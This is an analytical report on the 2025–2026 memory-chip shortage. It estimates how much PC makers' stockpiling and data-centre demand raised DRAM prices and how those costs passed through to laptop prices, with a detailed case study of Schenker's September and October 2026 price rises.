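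Later evidence suggests the checks didn't stop PC makers from overbuying. In November 2026, TrendForce found that earlier price rises had led some PC brands to order more memory than they needed (*Mounting Finished-Goods Inventories Prompt Some PC OEMs to Adjust Memory Procurement Plans*, a release on TechPowerUp). TrendForce doesn't say when the brands placed these orders, so some may date from before January. But Asus's inventory grew by 38% in the second quarter of 2026, well after the checks began.

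The checks were probably better at catching traders and other memory resellers than at catching PC makers. A memory maker can ask a reseller to name its customer, then look for the same customer in other buyers' orders. A PC maker is its own end customer, and it can justify a large order with an optimistic sales forecast or build the laptops early and keep the memory inside them.

Contract prices did rise more slowly after the first quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence that the checks worked. Long-term agreements and buyers' dwindling ability to pay are simpler explanations. The agreements may also have reduced inflated orders more than the checks did, since a buyer that must pay for what it orders has little reason to place duplicate orders. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) describe agreements that, unlike its older ones, contain specific commitments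 over several years. Digital Today (2026) reported that SK Hynix told investors in April it was considering a new structure for its own agreements. Lee and colleagues had recommended the same approach in 1997, describing contracts under which a buyer forecasts its needs 18 weeks ahead, may change the forecast by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and is then bound by that last figure.

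### How much of the price rise stockpiling can explain

Conventional DRAM cost 5.0 to 5.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. PC makers' stockpiling can explain only a small part of that increase, because it adds to demand only while stocks are growing. Asus had about two months' worth of memory in November 2025. A PC maker that started with that much and bought a third more than normal for four quarters would finish the year with six months' worth.

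How much stockpiling raises prices depends on how strongly buyers react to price, which economists call elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 1% rise in price reduces the amount people buy by about 0.2%. Memory probably has a low elasticity in the short run, since a laptop can't work without it and cloud companies readily accept higher prices. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that supply is fixed and that PC makers' stockpiling adds 5% to demand, as in the earlier example.

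| Elasticity | Price rise caused by 5% more demand | Extra demand needed for a fivefold price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 62% |

A price rise of 28% or even 63% is far less than a fivefold increase, though it would be serious in an ordinary year. It would also fade once PC makers stopped adding to their stockpiles.

Data centre demand could account for much more. Morgan Stanley estimated that the major cloud companies' spending on AI servers would grow from $285 billion in 2024 to $621 billion in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*. Some of that money covers higher prices, so the number of servers grew by less than spending.

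Price changes as stockpiles began to shrink also point to data centres as a cause of the shortage. In spring 2026, TrendForce found that retail prices of DDR5 modules had fallen sharply in the US, Europe and China, according to PC Gamer's *Trendforce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen 'sharply'*, although the magazine itself saw little sign of cheaper modules. Contract prices, which large buyers pay memory makers, didn't fall. Sellers with too much stock could lower shop prices for a while, but they couldn't change contract prices.

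PC sales then fell, but contract prices kept rising. IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) had warned in June that early buying was temporarily hiding the market's weakness. By October, global PC shipments had fallen 20% in a year, according to Hale's *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (2026). TrendForce's November release, published by TechPowerUp, put third-quarter laptop shipments 15.8% below the second quarter's and said that PC makers' DRAM stocks, measured in weeks of use, had been growing since the third quarter. Yet it forecast that PC DRAM contract prices would rise another 13–18% in the fourth quarter. If PC makers' purchases had been the main cause of the shortage, prices should have begun to fall by then.

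Weak sales could account for much of the growth in those stocks, without any new stockpiling. A PC maker that has 200 units of memory and uses 100 a month has two months' worth. If its use falls by 15.8%, the same 200 units last almost two and a half months.

Cloud companies may have been overbuying too, which is the weakest part of the case for data centre demand. They buy far more DRAM than PC makers do, so even a modest increase in their stocks would affect supply more than all of Asus and Acer's stockpiling. The executive who told Nikkei Asia about the huge orders for AI equipment qualified the account with "If the numbers are real".

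Orders can fall when cloud companies stop stockpiling, as happened with SSDs. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies sharply reduced their SSD orders for 2027, partly because they already had large stocks. The reduction was larger than the additional orders from North America. Some Chinese companies also cut orders for server DRAM that long-term agreements didn't cover, but North American buyers took that memory. Customers were evidently still waiting for DRAM in November 2026, although the buyers who took it may also have been stockpiling.

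The available evidence suggests that PC makers' stockpiling made prices rise faster in late 2025 and early 2026, perhaps by tens of percent at its height, and that data centre demand explains most of the increase and nearly all of its persistence. A more precise estimate would require knowing how much DRAM PC makers and cloud companies hold, counted in bits because the value of a stockpile rises with the price. It would also require comparing the memory shipped to each group with the memory in the machines it sold or put to use. The checks must have given Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron some of this information, but it is commercially sensitive. Cancelled orders would be easier for outsiders to notice. Daishin Securities, a Korean broker, treats the cancellation of multiple bookings as a sign that the market has peaked, and according to Digital Today's *Memory chip inventories hit bottom supply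 shortages deepen*, it didn't expect such cancellations for some time if memory makers continued to limit investment.

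## How a rise in memory cost reaches the price of a laptop

A laptop's price covers the processor, screen, battery, assembly and sellers' margins as well as memory, so a fivefold rise in the price of DRAM raises the laptop's price less than fivefold. Economists call the part of a cost increase that a seller adds to its own price "pass-through". If a laptop's parts cost $100 more and its price goes up by $80, pass-through is 80%. It can be more than 100%, and it often comes months after the cost increase.

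### The parts of a $900 laptop

TrendForce's September report on laptops tracks the cost of a mainstream model that had a list price of $900 in the first quarter of 2025, before memory ran short. The processor, DRAM and SSD made up about 45% of the total cost of its parts then, and 68% by the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce estimates that a brand would have to charge about 80% more for a comparable laptop, or $1,620, to keep the same gross margin (the share of the price left after the direct cost of the product).

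Those two shares are enough to estimate how much more the parts cost. Suppose they originally cost 100, with 45 for the three core components and 55 for everything else. If everything else still costs 55 but now makes up 32% of the total, the total must be 55/0.32, or about 172. The parts therefore cost about 72% more, and the cost of the three core components rose from 45 to about 117, or 2.6 times as much.

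Most of that increase came from memory and storage. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (March 2026) puts DRAM and the SSD at about 15 of the original 100 in normal times, which leaves 30 for the processor. Even if the processor became 50% more expensive, it would add only 15 to the total. DRAM and the SSD would have to add the other 57, making them nearly five times as expensive as before.

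In March, TrendForce had estimated that the core components' share could reach 58% and the laptop's price could rise by nearly 40%. The same calculation gives 55/0.42, or 131, so the parts would have cost only 31% more. Both of TrendForce's price estimates are therefore eight or nine percentage points higher than the shares imply.

The margins of distributors and shops, which the March estimate included, can't explain the gap, because if every seller keeps the same percentage margin, the final price rises by the same percentage as the direct cost. Rounding explains some of the gap. The 45% and 68% could each be off by half a point, which would allow the cost of parts to have risen by up to 76%. But rounding could have raised the March figure of 31% only to 34%.

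A small rise in the price of the other parts fits the estimates better. If those parts cost 5% more than in early 2025, the total comes to 138 at a share of 58% and 180 at a share of 68%, which matches both estimates. This is a guess, because TrendForce attributed the increase to memory and processors alone in its March release. It is plausible, though, because Evertiq's *Rising component costs could push notebook shipments lower in 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce also sees pressure on the supply and cost of circuit boards, capacitors and power-management chips.

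HP's figures provide a check from a buyer of the parts. Its finance chief said in November 2026 that memory and storage had risen from 15–18% of the bill of materials at the start of the fiscal year, in November 2025, to close to 40% in the quarter to October 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). Most of the rise had happened by June, when Notebookcheck's *Laptop prices climb as RAM becomes a major cost driver* put the share at about 35%.

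If HP's other parts cost the same as before, its bill of materials rose by 37–42%, and memory and storage became 3.0 to 3.8 times as expensive. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about the same factor, 3.4 to 3.8, between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The increase in HP's bill of materials is smaller than TrendForce's 72% partly because it starts later and leaves out processors. HP has also changed the components in some PCs to save money, which would lower its costs but not the cost of a laptop with unchanged specifications.

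### Adding the extra cost or keeping the percentage

TrendForce's 80% is the price rise a brand would need to keep the same percentage margin. A brand that only wanted to recover its extra cost could raise the price by much less. How much less depends on the dollar cost of the parts. For early 2025 the table uses $600, a round number chosen for illustration, not a TrendForce figure. The other $300 of the laptop's price covers assembly, shipping, the retailer's share, and the PC maker's overheads and profit.

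| | Early 2025 | Price unchanged | Add only the extra cost | Keep the percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $600 | $1,031 | $1,031 | $1,031 |
| Left for everything else | $300 | –$131 | $300 | $516 |
| Price | $900 | $900 | $1,331 | $1,547 |
| Price rise | | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Margin over parts | 33% | –15% | 23% | 33% |

A company that paid current prices for all its parts couldn't keep the laptop at $900, because the parts alone would cost more than that. Adding only the extra cost would raise the price by 48%, or by 40% if the parts had originally cost $500 and 56% if they had cost $700. Keeping the same percentage margin would raise the price by 72% in all three cases.

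Most of the other $300 has little to do with memory, which is the case for adding only the extra cost to the price. Assembling and shipping a laptop costs about the same whether its memory module costs $70 or $384. But some costs grow with the price, such as card fees, insurance and interest on stock. A PC maker that sells fewer laptops also has to spread its overheads over fewer machines. If sales fell by a fifth, it would need $375 from each laptop instead of $300 to bring in the same total, and would have to charge $1,406.

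Evidence from other markets favours the extra-cost rule. Sangani (2023), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, examined gasoline and several foods, for which the amount of raw material in each unit can be measured. When the raw material for one unit became $1 more expensive, the price usually rose by about $1 in the long run. If a product costs $2 to make and sells for $4, a seller who passes on a 20-cent cost increase in full raises the price by only 5%, although the cost has risen by 10%. Earlier researchers compared percentages, so they concluded that companies were absorbing part of the increase.

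Sangani also looked for the extra profit that the percentage rule should produce. A gas station with a fixed 5% markup would earn twice as much per gallon if the wholesale price rose from $1 to $2, so existing stations should become more profitable or new ones should open. Sangani found no sign of either.

Laptops may not follow this pattern as closely. PC makers can respond to higher costs by fitting less memory or a cheaper screen, an option gas stations don't have with a gallon of fuel. PC makers also face a far larger cost increase than is usual in ordinary commodity markets. Still, some laptop companies say they follow the extra-cost rule. Patel (2026) says in *Navigating the volatile silicon market* that Framework, a US maker of repairable laptops, limits its memory price increases to what its suppliers have added. Schenker also says it passes on higher costs without adding margin.

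Under the extra-cost rule, the prices of cheap laptops rise by the largest percentage. If memory adds $200 to the cost of both a $500 laptop and a $2,000 one, the first goes up by 40% and the second by 10%. The real difference is smaller because expensive laptops usually contain more memory. Sangani found the same pattern in coffee. A 10% rise in the price of coffee beans raised the price of the cheapest fifth of coffee products by nearly 6% and that of the most expensive fifth by less than 2%, according to a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026).

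A laptop usually passes through several sellers, and each sets its own price. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's then competition authority, explains that the effect on the shop price is the product of the pass-through rates at each stage. If a PC maker keeps a 20% gross margin and a retailer keeps 10%, an extra $100 for memory raises the PC maker's price by $125 and the retailer's by $139. If both added only the extra cost, the shop price would rise by $100.

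### Cheap stock and the delay

In its September report, TrendForce found that stocks of cheaper parts were delaying the rise in retail prices and protecting brands' margins, but that brands were gradually using up those stocks. Once the stocks ran out, the prices of new laptops would reflect the current prices of processors, DRAM and SSDs much more closely.

Framework has described this process more openly than most companies. In March 2026, it was selling DDR5 for $12–16 per gigabyte and setting prices as close as it could to its average purchase cost, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of its modules therefore cost less than in other shops and some cost more, and it advised customers to buy the more expensive ones elsewhere.

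By May, Framework had sold much of the SSD stock it had bought in 2025, and replacements cost several times as much. Notebookcheck quotes the company as saying that some prices were an average of old and new costs and that it expected to charge the full new cost for most capacities a month later. Its DDR5 stock lasted longer, and it kept DDR5 prices steady for several months before raising them on 16, 32 and 48 GB modules in November.

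How fast a laptop's price rises depends on which memory cost the seller uses to set it. Suppose a PC maker has 300 memory modules that cost $100 each. The price of a new module then rises to $200, and every month the company uses 100 modules and buys 100 more.

| Month | Oldest stock first | Average cost of stock | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $125 | $200 |
| 2 | $100 | $144 | $200 |
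| 3 | $100 | $158 | $200 |
| 4 | $200 | $168 | $200 |

Using the oldest cost first keeps the laptop's price steady for three months and then raises it all at once. Using the average cost spreads the increase out, and the average is still well below $200 in the fourth month. Both methods use historical cost, meaning what the seller paid. A seller that uses replacement cost charges for a $200 module immediately, even though the one it is selling cost $100.

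Sellers have a good reason to price at replacement cost, though customers may see it as profiteering. If a shop buys a module for $100 and sells it for $120, but a replacement now costs $200, the shop has to find another $80 to restock. And if memory is scarce, a module that goes into a laptop today can't go into one that would sell for more next month. Pricing at historical cost has advantages too, since a PC maker with cheap stock can undercut its rivals. TrendForce found that competition for market share was one reason brands were still shipping aggressively.

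*Why our hardware prices change daily* (Zillmann, 2026), published on the website of the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus, describes a business customer who asked for a quote for ten laptops. Within 24 hours, the storage components in them had become more expensive, and the same package cost 400 francs more, an average of 40 francs per laptop. The retailer said it had to pass on suppliers' increases to keep selling the products.

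The retailer Digitec Galaxus says its prices depend partly on suppliers' offers, which it compares again whenever it needs more stock. When it needs another 100 screens, for instance, the best offer may have changed since the day before. Galaxus says its prices also depend on what competitors charge, so a rival's increase can affect them even if its own costs haven't changed.

Zillmann advised customers to decide quickly and buy spare parts before prices rose again. The advice also helps the retailer make sales, and customers who follow it add to the advance buying that worsens the shortage.

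Dell dealt with the same risk by shortening the time its quotes were valid. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg, a German university that buys Dell computers, told staff in *Important information regarding hardware purchases via the Dell framework agreement* that quotes were now valid for only 14 days and that PC and laptop prices would rise on 31 March 2026. The shorter period makes the seller less likely to have to deliver a laptop at a price based on last month's memory costs.

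A seller that can rarely change its prices has reason to include future cost increases in the prices it sets now. Ghassibe, Wanengkirtyo and Yotzov (2025), in *Intertemporal pass-through*, studied how UK companies responded in March 2019 when the government announced the tariffs it would charge if the country left the EU without a deal. Companies, especially those that seldom changed their prices, set new prices that reflected costs they only expected to face. A PC maker that agrees a price with a school for a whole year is in a similar position, while an online shop that changes its prices daily can wait until its costs rise.

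Most of the delay probably occurs before a laptop reaches the shop. PC makers negotiate memory prices by the quarter, hold stocks of parts and spend weeks building and shipping laptops, whereas a retailer such as Digitec Galaxus can change a price overnight. Nakamura and Zerom found a similar pattern in coffee, where nearly all the delay in prices came from wholesalers, not retailers.

Prices can also fall when a cheaper shipment arrives. In September, Framework announced in *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (2026) that it had obtained more LPCAMM2, a removable type of low-power laptop memory, at the same price as its previous shipment. It therefore extended an earlier price cut to its remaining and new pre-orders, but warned that quantities were limited.

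### How much of the cost sellers can pass on

Once PC makers have used up their cheap memory, the price of a laptop depends on how buyers and competitors react. In a market where many sellers offer the same product and all face the same cost increase, the pass-through, or share of the increase that buyers pay, is *S*/(*S* + *D*). *S* and *D* are the elasticities of supply and demand, the percentages by which sellers increase output and buyers cut purchases when the price rises by 1%. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers pay 75% of the extra cost. If buyers are more sensitive to price and *D* is also 3, they pay half.

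The laptop market has a few large sellers, so the effect of a cost increase on prices depends on whether it affects all of them or only one. The standard Cournot model can be used to calculate the difference. In this model, a few companies sell identical products, each decides how many to make, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises.

| Number of companies | Pass-through if all face the extra cost | Pass-through if only one does |
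|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

When competition is stronger, sellers pass on more of a shared cost increase because they have less profit to give up. HP's PC business had an operating margin of 3.0% in the quarter to October 2026, according to *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026). That margin would be $27 on a $900 laptop, far less than the $431 of extra cost in the earlier example. A company that faces a cost increase alone can pass on less of it, because its customers can buy from someone else.

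*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2017) found a similar difference among US oil refineries. The fracking boom gave some refineries much cheaper crude oil, while others nearby, selling the same fuels, paid nearly as much as before. When one company's crude cost changed by $1, its price changed by only about 5–7 cents, but when the whole industry's cost changed by $1, prices changed by close to $1. Laptops differ from one another more than gasoline does, so a PC maker can probably pass on more of its own costs than a refinery can.

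The memory shortage raises costs for every PC maker, so theory predicts that buyers will pay most of the increase. Makers may then raise prices at about the same time without any agreement between them. *Tariff Shocks as Natural Experiments* (Faghani, 2026) makes this point about tariffs, another cost that competitors share, but adds that the same conditions make collusion easier to carry out and harder to detect.

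Pass-through also depends on how buyers' sensitivity to price changes as the price rises. In the Cournot model, buyers become more sensitive at higher prices, so sellers pass on less of the cost. If sensitivity stays the same, a single seller does best by keeping its percentage margin constant. In the $600 example, that means raising the price by $647 to cover $431 of extra cost, a pass-through of 150%. This could happen if the most price-sensitive customers stop buying first and those who remain will pay almost anything. RBB Economics notes that few researchers have measured how sensitivity changes with price for real products, so we can't tell from theory alone which pricing rule suits laptops best.

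Businesses seem less sensitive to price than households. HP's PC revenue from businesses rose 23% in the quarter to October 2026, while its consumer revenue fell 7%, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). But businesses were also buying more expensive models, so the difference isn't due to price alone.

TrendForce's *Rising Costs Threaten Notebook Demand in 2027* (2026) forecasts that laptop shipments will fall by a low-single-digit percentage in 2027. Evertiq reports that the fall could reach the high single digits if DRAM and processor prices stay high and brands pass on more of the cost. Brands can instead accept lower margins or cut specifications, such as the amount of memory.

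The shortage doesn't raise every company's costs equally, because some PC makers still have memory they bought at lower prices. *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) cautions that the way prices respond to a shared cost may not show how they respond to one that affects only some products. In the Cournot model with five companies, a saving of $100 per laptop at one of them lowers the price by only $17, and that company keeps the other $83. If all five have the same saving, the price falls by $83. Cheap stock therefore protects buyers mainly when most PC makers have it. When only a few do, it mostly adds to their profits, which is consistent with Acer's strong third-quarter results. Both price reductions would disappear if companies set prices by what it costs to replace their memory rather than by what they paid for it.

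Small companies without long-term agreements are at a disadvantage because they pay more for memory during a shortage. Suppose the shortage adds $300 to the cost of a laptop at four large PC makers and $400 at a small one that pays close to the spot price. In the same model, the market price rises by $267. Each large company earns $33 less per laptop, and the small one earns $133 less. To recover the full $400, the small company needs customers who want something the large brands don't offer.

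## Schenker's two price rises in September and October 2026

Schenker Technologies, a computer maker in Leipzig, sells laptops and desktop PCs under two brands, XMG and Schenker. Private customers buy them from its online shop, bestware.com, which replaced an older shop in 2018 and sells across Europe, according to *GAMING DEALS 2026 auf bestware.com* (2026), a company press release on the German hardware site Hartware. Customers choose the memory and SSD, and often the processor, screen or graphics chip, and the company assembles each machine in-house. It also sells "prebuilds", ready-made laptops with fixed parts that ship sooner.

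A company that builds to order holds few finished laptops containing memory bought last quarter. If Schenker buys memory the way most system builders do, it pays higher memory prices within weeks and can raise its own prices at once in its online shop. Small companies also have less money to cover a loss while they wait for costs to fall. *Framework nearly doubles memory pricing for 32GB, 64GB Laptop 13 Pro overnight* (Freedman, 2026) quotes Framework's chief executive as saying that absorbing its supplier's increases would put "our ability to operate at real financial risk".

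Schenker had already raised some prices earlier in the year. In February, the starting price of the XMG Apex 17, a 17-inch gaming laptop, rose from €1,899 to €2,049. Notebookcheck's *XMG Apex 17 gets significantly more expensive* reports that Schenker attributed the increase to rising component costs and said more changes were possible later in the year. By August, bestware listed the Apex 17 from €2,249 and the XMG Apex 16 Max from €2,499. A headline in ComputerBase's 2025 news roundup *HBM4 mit 11 Gbps* had put the Apex 16 Max at under €2,000.

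These laptops were expensive even before the shortage. In February, a Lenovo with the same graphics chip as the Apex 17 and a higher Notebookcheck rating started at €1,519. Schenker depended on customers who would pay more for an unusually fast processor or the ability to choose their own parts.

### The rise of 18 September

Ernicke's *Notebook-Preise steigen*, on the German hardware site ComputerBase, gives the fullest account of both rises. Schenker raised the prices of most of its current laptops on 18 September. Starting prices usually rose by €100–150. The largest increase was €300, on the Schenker Key 18 Pro.

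Schenker kept the starting price of the XMG Neo 16, released only in late August, but raised the surcharge for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top graphics chip, by €120. It did not change the prices of the XMG Evo or the Schenker Connect, Element and Work series. On two models, it slightly reduced the surcharge for the less powerful RTX 5070, but by less than it had raised their starting prices.

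Schenker announced the changes on Reddit, according to TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'*, and posted the full list in a ComputerBase forum thread that it keeps for price changes.

### The rise of 2 October

Two weeks later, Schenker announced a second price rise. It said the memory market had tightened considerably within a few weeks, and also cited the euro's exchange rate against the dollar. Depending on the model, the two rises together raised starting prices by €70–350 from their early September level.

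Three rows from Schenker's published table of the changes appear below, beside the earlier prices from bestware.com. All three laptops come with 32 GB of memory at the starting price.

| Model | Earlier starting price | Total rise since early September |
|---|---|---|
| XMG Apex 16 (M26) | €2,399 | €300 (12.5%) |
| XMG Apex 16 Max (M25) | €2,499 | €350 (14.0%) |
| XMG Apex 17 (M25) | €2,249 | €350 (15.6%) |

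The Apex 16 price comes from bestware's shop page *XMG APEX 16 (M26)*, which has a launch discount valid until 21 September, so the price probably predates the first rise. The surcharge for a faster processor, AMD's Ryzen 9 9955HX, also went up by €40 on that model and the Apex 16 Max.

For many models, the October rise was probably the larger of the two. If the Apex 17 went up by the usual €100–150 in September, the October rise added another €200–250. The Key 18 Pro had already gone up by €300, so the October rise added at most €50 to its starting price. The October rise also affected more models. Ernicke reports that only some Schenker-brand models still sold at their old prices, which implies that the XMG Evo and the Neo 16 were no longer exempt.

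The exchange rate can explain only a little of this. Suppose a laptop contains €1,500 worth of parts priced in dollars. If the euro loses 2% of its value, those parts cost €31 more, or €36 with Germany's 19% value-added tax (VAT). The euro would have had to fall by about 10% in two weeks to add €200 to the price.

### What "six times as expensive" measures

Schenker supported the September rise with an index of laptop memory prices. It picked three DDR5 SO-DIMMs that were still widely available and looked up the lowest price of each, month by month, on Geizhals, a price comparison site. By September 2026, these modules cost nearly six times as much as in July 2025, the index's baseline.

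The headline of Morales (2026), *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, rounded "nearly six" up to six and shortened the period from about fourteen months (July 2025 to September 2026) to twelve. TechRadar stayed closer to the original with "close to 6x the price it was before the RAM crisis".

The figures in ComputerBase's own monthly survey of shop prices look much lower. Günsch reported in *Speicherpreise im Check* on 17 September, the day before Schenker's first rise, that desktop memory kits cost 370% more than a year earlier and SSDs 129% more. Part of the gap comes from wording, because a 370% rise makes a price 4.7 times as high, while a sixfold price is a 500% rise. The next table puts the figures on the same scale and adds 3DCenter's index of German DDR5 prices, as reported in TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026).

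| Source | Products | Period | Price compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schenker | Three DDR5 laptop modules | July 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 6 times |
| 3DCenter | DDR5 kits | July 2025 to August 2026 | 4.9 times |
| ComputerBase | Desktop memory kits | September 2025 to September 2026 | 4.7 times |
| ComputerBase | SSDs | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.3 times |

The starting month accounts for some of the remaining difference. ComputerBase's survey includes eight 32 GB DDR5 kits, which cost 4.4 times as much in mid-August 2026 as in mid-September 2025. The 3DCenter index, which starts in July 2025, stood at 4.9 in August 2026. If prices in the two groups moved alike, they had already risen by about 10% between July and September 2025. Adjusting for this would make Schenker's modules about five and a half times as expensive over twelve months, so the "12 months" in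 the headline exaggerates the rise only moderately.

The type of product also affects the size of the increase. Desktop kits often have heat spreaders, coloured lighting and a brand premium, none of which became five times as expensive. In ComputerBase's survey, the two cheapest 32 GB DDR5 kits of September 2025, at €84 and €87, rose by 431% and 417%. The two most expensive, at €126 and €136, rose by 336% and 305%. SO-DIMMs are usually plain boards with chips on them, so their prices should follow chip prices more closely. The survey also includes a kit of older DDR4 memory that rose by only 205%, but leaving it out raises the average increase by only about ten percentage points.

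SSDs rose far less because they contain NAND flash, which has a separate market, along with a controller chip and other parts.

Most of the weaknesses in Schenker's method would make the increase look smaller. The method uses the lowest price of each month, which, when prices are rising, often comes from the first days of the month or from a shop selling off old stock. It also includes only modules that were still easy to find, and scarce ones may have risen more in price. With just three products, though, one unusual offer could move the whole index.

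Shop prices also differ from what PC makers pay. According to Notebookcheck, German shop prices for memory more than quadrupled between September 2025 and January 2026 and then hardly moved until June, while costs for industrial buyers kept rising. Schenker says its own purchase prices rose in roughly the same proportion as the index. This is believable because the contract prices Cailianshe gives for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026. But the index shows only proportional changes, not how many euros Schenker pays for a module.

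### Whether memory explains the size of the rises

ComputerBase's prices for desktop memory can be used to estimate roughly how much laptop memory rose in euros. The eight 32 GB DDR5 kits averaged €112 in September 2025 and €524 a year later. The increase of a little over €400 is more than enough to account for the €300–350 that Schenker added to these laptops in the autumn.

The timing fits less well. The average kit price rose by only €26 between mid-August and mid-September, while Schenker's first rise was usually €100–150. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, which would add €52–79 to the price of a €524 kit. Schenker's October rise on the Apex 17 was probably more than twice that amount.

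Schenker may have paid much more than contract prices, as small buyers tend to in a shortage. The two rises probably also recovered costs from earlier months. Günsch found in July that shop prices were climbing again after four stable months. If Schenker or its suppliers had been using up older, cheaper modules until the summer, then when those ran out its costs would have jumped by more than the market moved in any one month. Building to order shortens the delay between a rise in memory costs and a rise in laptop prices but doesn't remove it.

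Memory module prices alone don't explain the €700 (37%) rise in the Apex 17's list price between early February and October. A 32 GB kit went from €100 to nearly €600, which would explain less than €500 of the rise even if the February price of €1,899 had included none of the increase in memory costs since 2025. This assumes that the cheapest configuration stayed the same. If the earlier one had less memory or a smaller SSD, part of the €700 paid for better equipment.

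### Costs other than memory modules

Schenker said it was also paying more for circuit boards, electronic components, processors, graphics chips and graphics memory. TrendForce's estimates for a mainstream laptop support the claim about processors.

Graphics memory is also DRAM, so the shortage affects both a gaming laptop's SO-DIMMs and the memory attached to its graphics chip. In September, TechRadar relayed a report that Micron had stopped making 2 GB modules of GDDR7, the current type of graphics memory, and that this could affect Nvidia's supply.

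Hartware's *Black Deals auf bestware.com* (2026), a Schenker press release of 2 November, attributes sharp price rises and limited availability of graphics chips such as the RTX 5090 to a poorer supply of graphics memory. Schenker discounted all its configurable laptops that month except the RTX 5090 versions of the Neo 16 and Key 18 Pro. The €120 surcharge in September was an early sign of the same problem.

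### What Schenker said about its margins

In September, Schenker said the higher prices didn't reflect a general increase in its margin and that it wanted to pass on actual purchase prices as directly as possible. In October, it repeated that the changes reflected higher costs and weren't meant to widen margins.

That could mean keeping the same margin in euros or the same percentage. The next table uses the Apex 17's prices without VAT and assumes, for illustration, that Schenker's margin before September was 20% of the price.

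| | Before the rises | Same margin in euros | Same percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price without VAT | €1,890 | €2,184 | €2,184 |
| Direct cost | €1,512 | €1,806 | €1,747 |
| Margin | €378 (20%) | €378 (17%) | €437 (20%) |

If costs rose by only €235, Schenker earns €59 more per laptop, but its percentage margin hasn't increased. Its wording in September suggests that it kept the same margin in euros, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing its invoices.

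A partial check on the price of extra memory shows no sign that Schenker was adding an unusually large markup. In November, bestware.com listed two prebuilt Apex 17 laptops with the same processor, graphics chip and screen. The one with 16 GB of memory and a 500 GB SSD cost €2,499, and the one with 32 GB and a 1 TB SSD cost €2,899. Schenker therefore charged €400 for the extra 16 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage, or €300 after the discounts it was offering. In mid-September, half the shop price of a 32 GB desktop kit was €222–297. Subtracting that from the list price difference leaves roughly €100–180 for the extra storage, and the discounted difference leaves much less.

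### List prices and sale prices in November

The table compares the starting list prices from before the rises with those in the November press release. It also shows what customers paid in two sales, rounded to the nearest euro.

| Model | List price before | List price, 2 November | Sale price before | Sale price, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMG Core 15 | €2,149 | €2,449 | €1,827 | €2,082 |
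| XMG Core 16 | €2,149 | €2,449 | €1,719 | €2,082 |
| XMG Focus 17 | €2,499 | €2,849 | €2,124 | €2,422 |
| XMG Pro 16 VE (M26) | €2,399 | €2,699 | €2,279 | €2,375 |
| XMG Apex 17 | €2,249 | €2,599 | none listed | €2,079 |

The earlier figures for the Pro 16 VE come from bestware's *XMG PRO 16 VE (M26)* and its 5% launch discount. Those for the Core and Focus models come from the August sale. All five list prices rose by €300 or €350, within the range Schenker had announced. The Apex 17's new price is exactly €350 above the old one, so Schenker apparently hadn't raised it a third time by 2 November.

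The price customers paid depended heavily on the discount. The Focus 17 and Core 15 were 15% off in both sales, so their sale prices rose by 14%, the same as their list prices. The Core 16's discount shrank from 20% to 15%, and its sale price rose by 21%. The Apex 17 was 20% off in November, which more than cancelled the two autumn rises and brought it within about €30 of its February list price.

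If Schenker had kept only 20% of the Apex 17's list price, the 20% discount would have left it with nothing. Either its usual margin was higher, the discounted machines contained cheaper parts, or it was willing to sell them at almost no profit. Clearing an older model could explain any of these.

Ready-made laptops were sometimes cheaper than those built to order. A ready-made Focus 17 with 32 GB of memory, a 1 TB SSD and Windows cost €2,199 in the November sale, €223 less than the cheapest configurable version. Schenker would have bought the memory for the ready-made laptop earlier, possibly at a lower price, but it may also have discounted the laptop to clear stock.

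### The promise to cut prices

Schenker said it would also adjust its selling prices if its purchase costs fell. Ernicke compares this with Framework, which had refunded earlier buyers when it cut its memory prices. Schenker's promise is looser, since the company gave no amount or deadline. It did reduce its RTX 5070 surcharges in September while raising the prices of other options.

Customers can test the promise by comparing the Geizhals prices of common SO-DIMMs with the starting prices on bestware.com over time. A lag of several weeks would be reasonable if Schenker still had expensive modules to use up. A cut in list prices would be better evidence than a sale, because Schenker also held sales while its costs were rising.

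By November, Schenker had had little opportunity to keep its promise. It expected memory to stay scarce through 2027, and its press release described the sale as probably the cheapest chance to buy before the next round of price rises. This warning also helped advertise the sale, which ran until 1 December under the slogan "It's Now or Never".

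## What other makers charged, and what buyers got

Schenker's autumn increases came late in a long run of industry-wide price rises. According to a press release from the research firm Omdia, published in Hartware's *Omdia* (2026), PC makers other than Apple began raising prices at the end of 2025 and adjusted them every quarter after that. Omdia found that comparable product lines cost about 20–40% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Some makers also put less memory in their laptops, and many customers delayed buying.

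### Price rises from Dell to Acer

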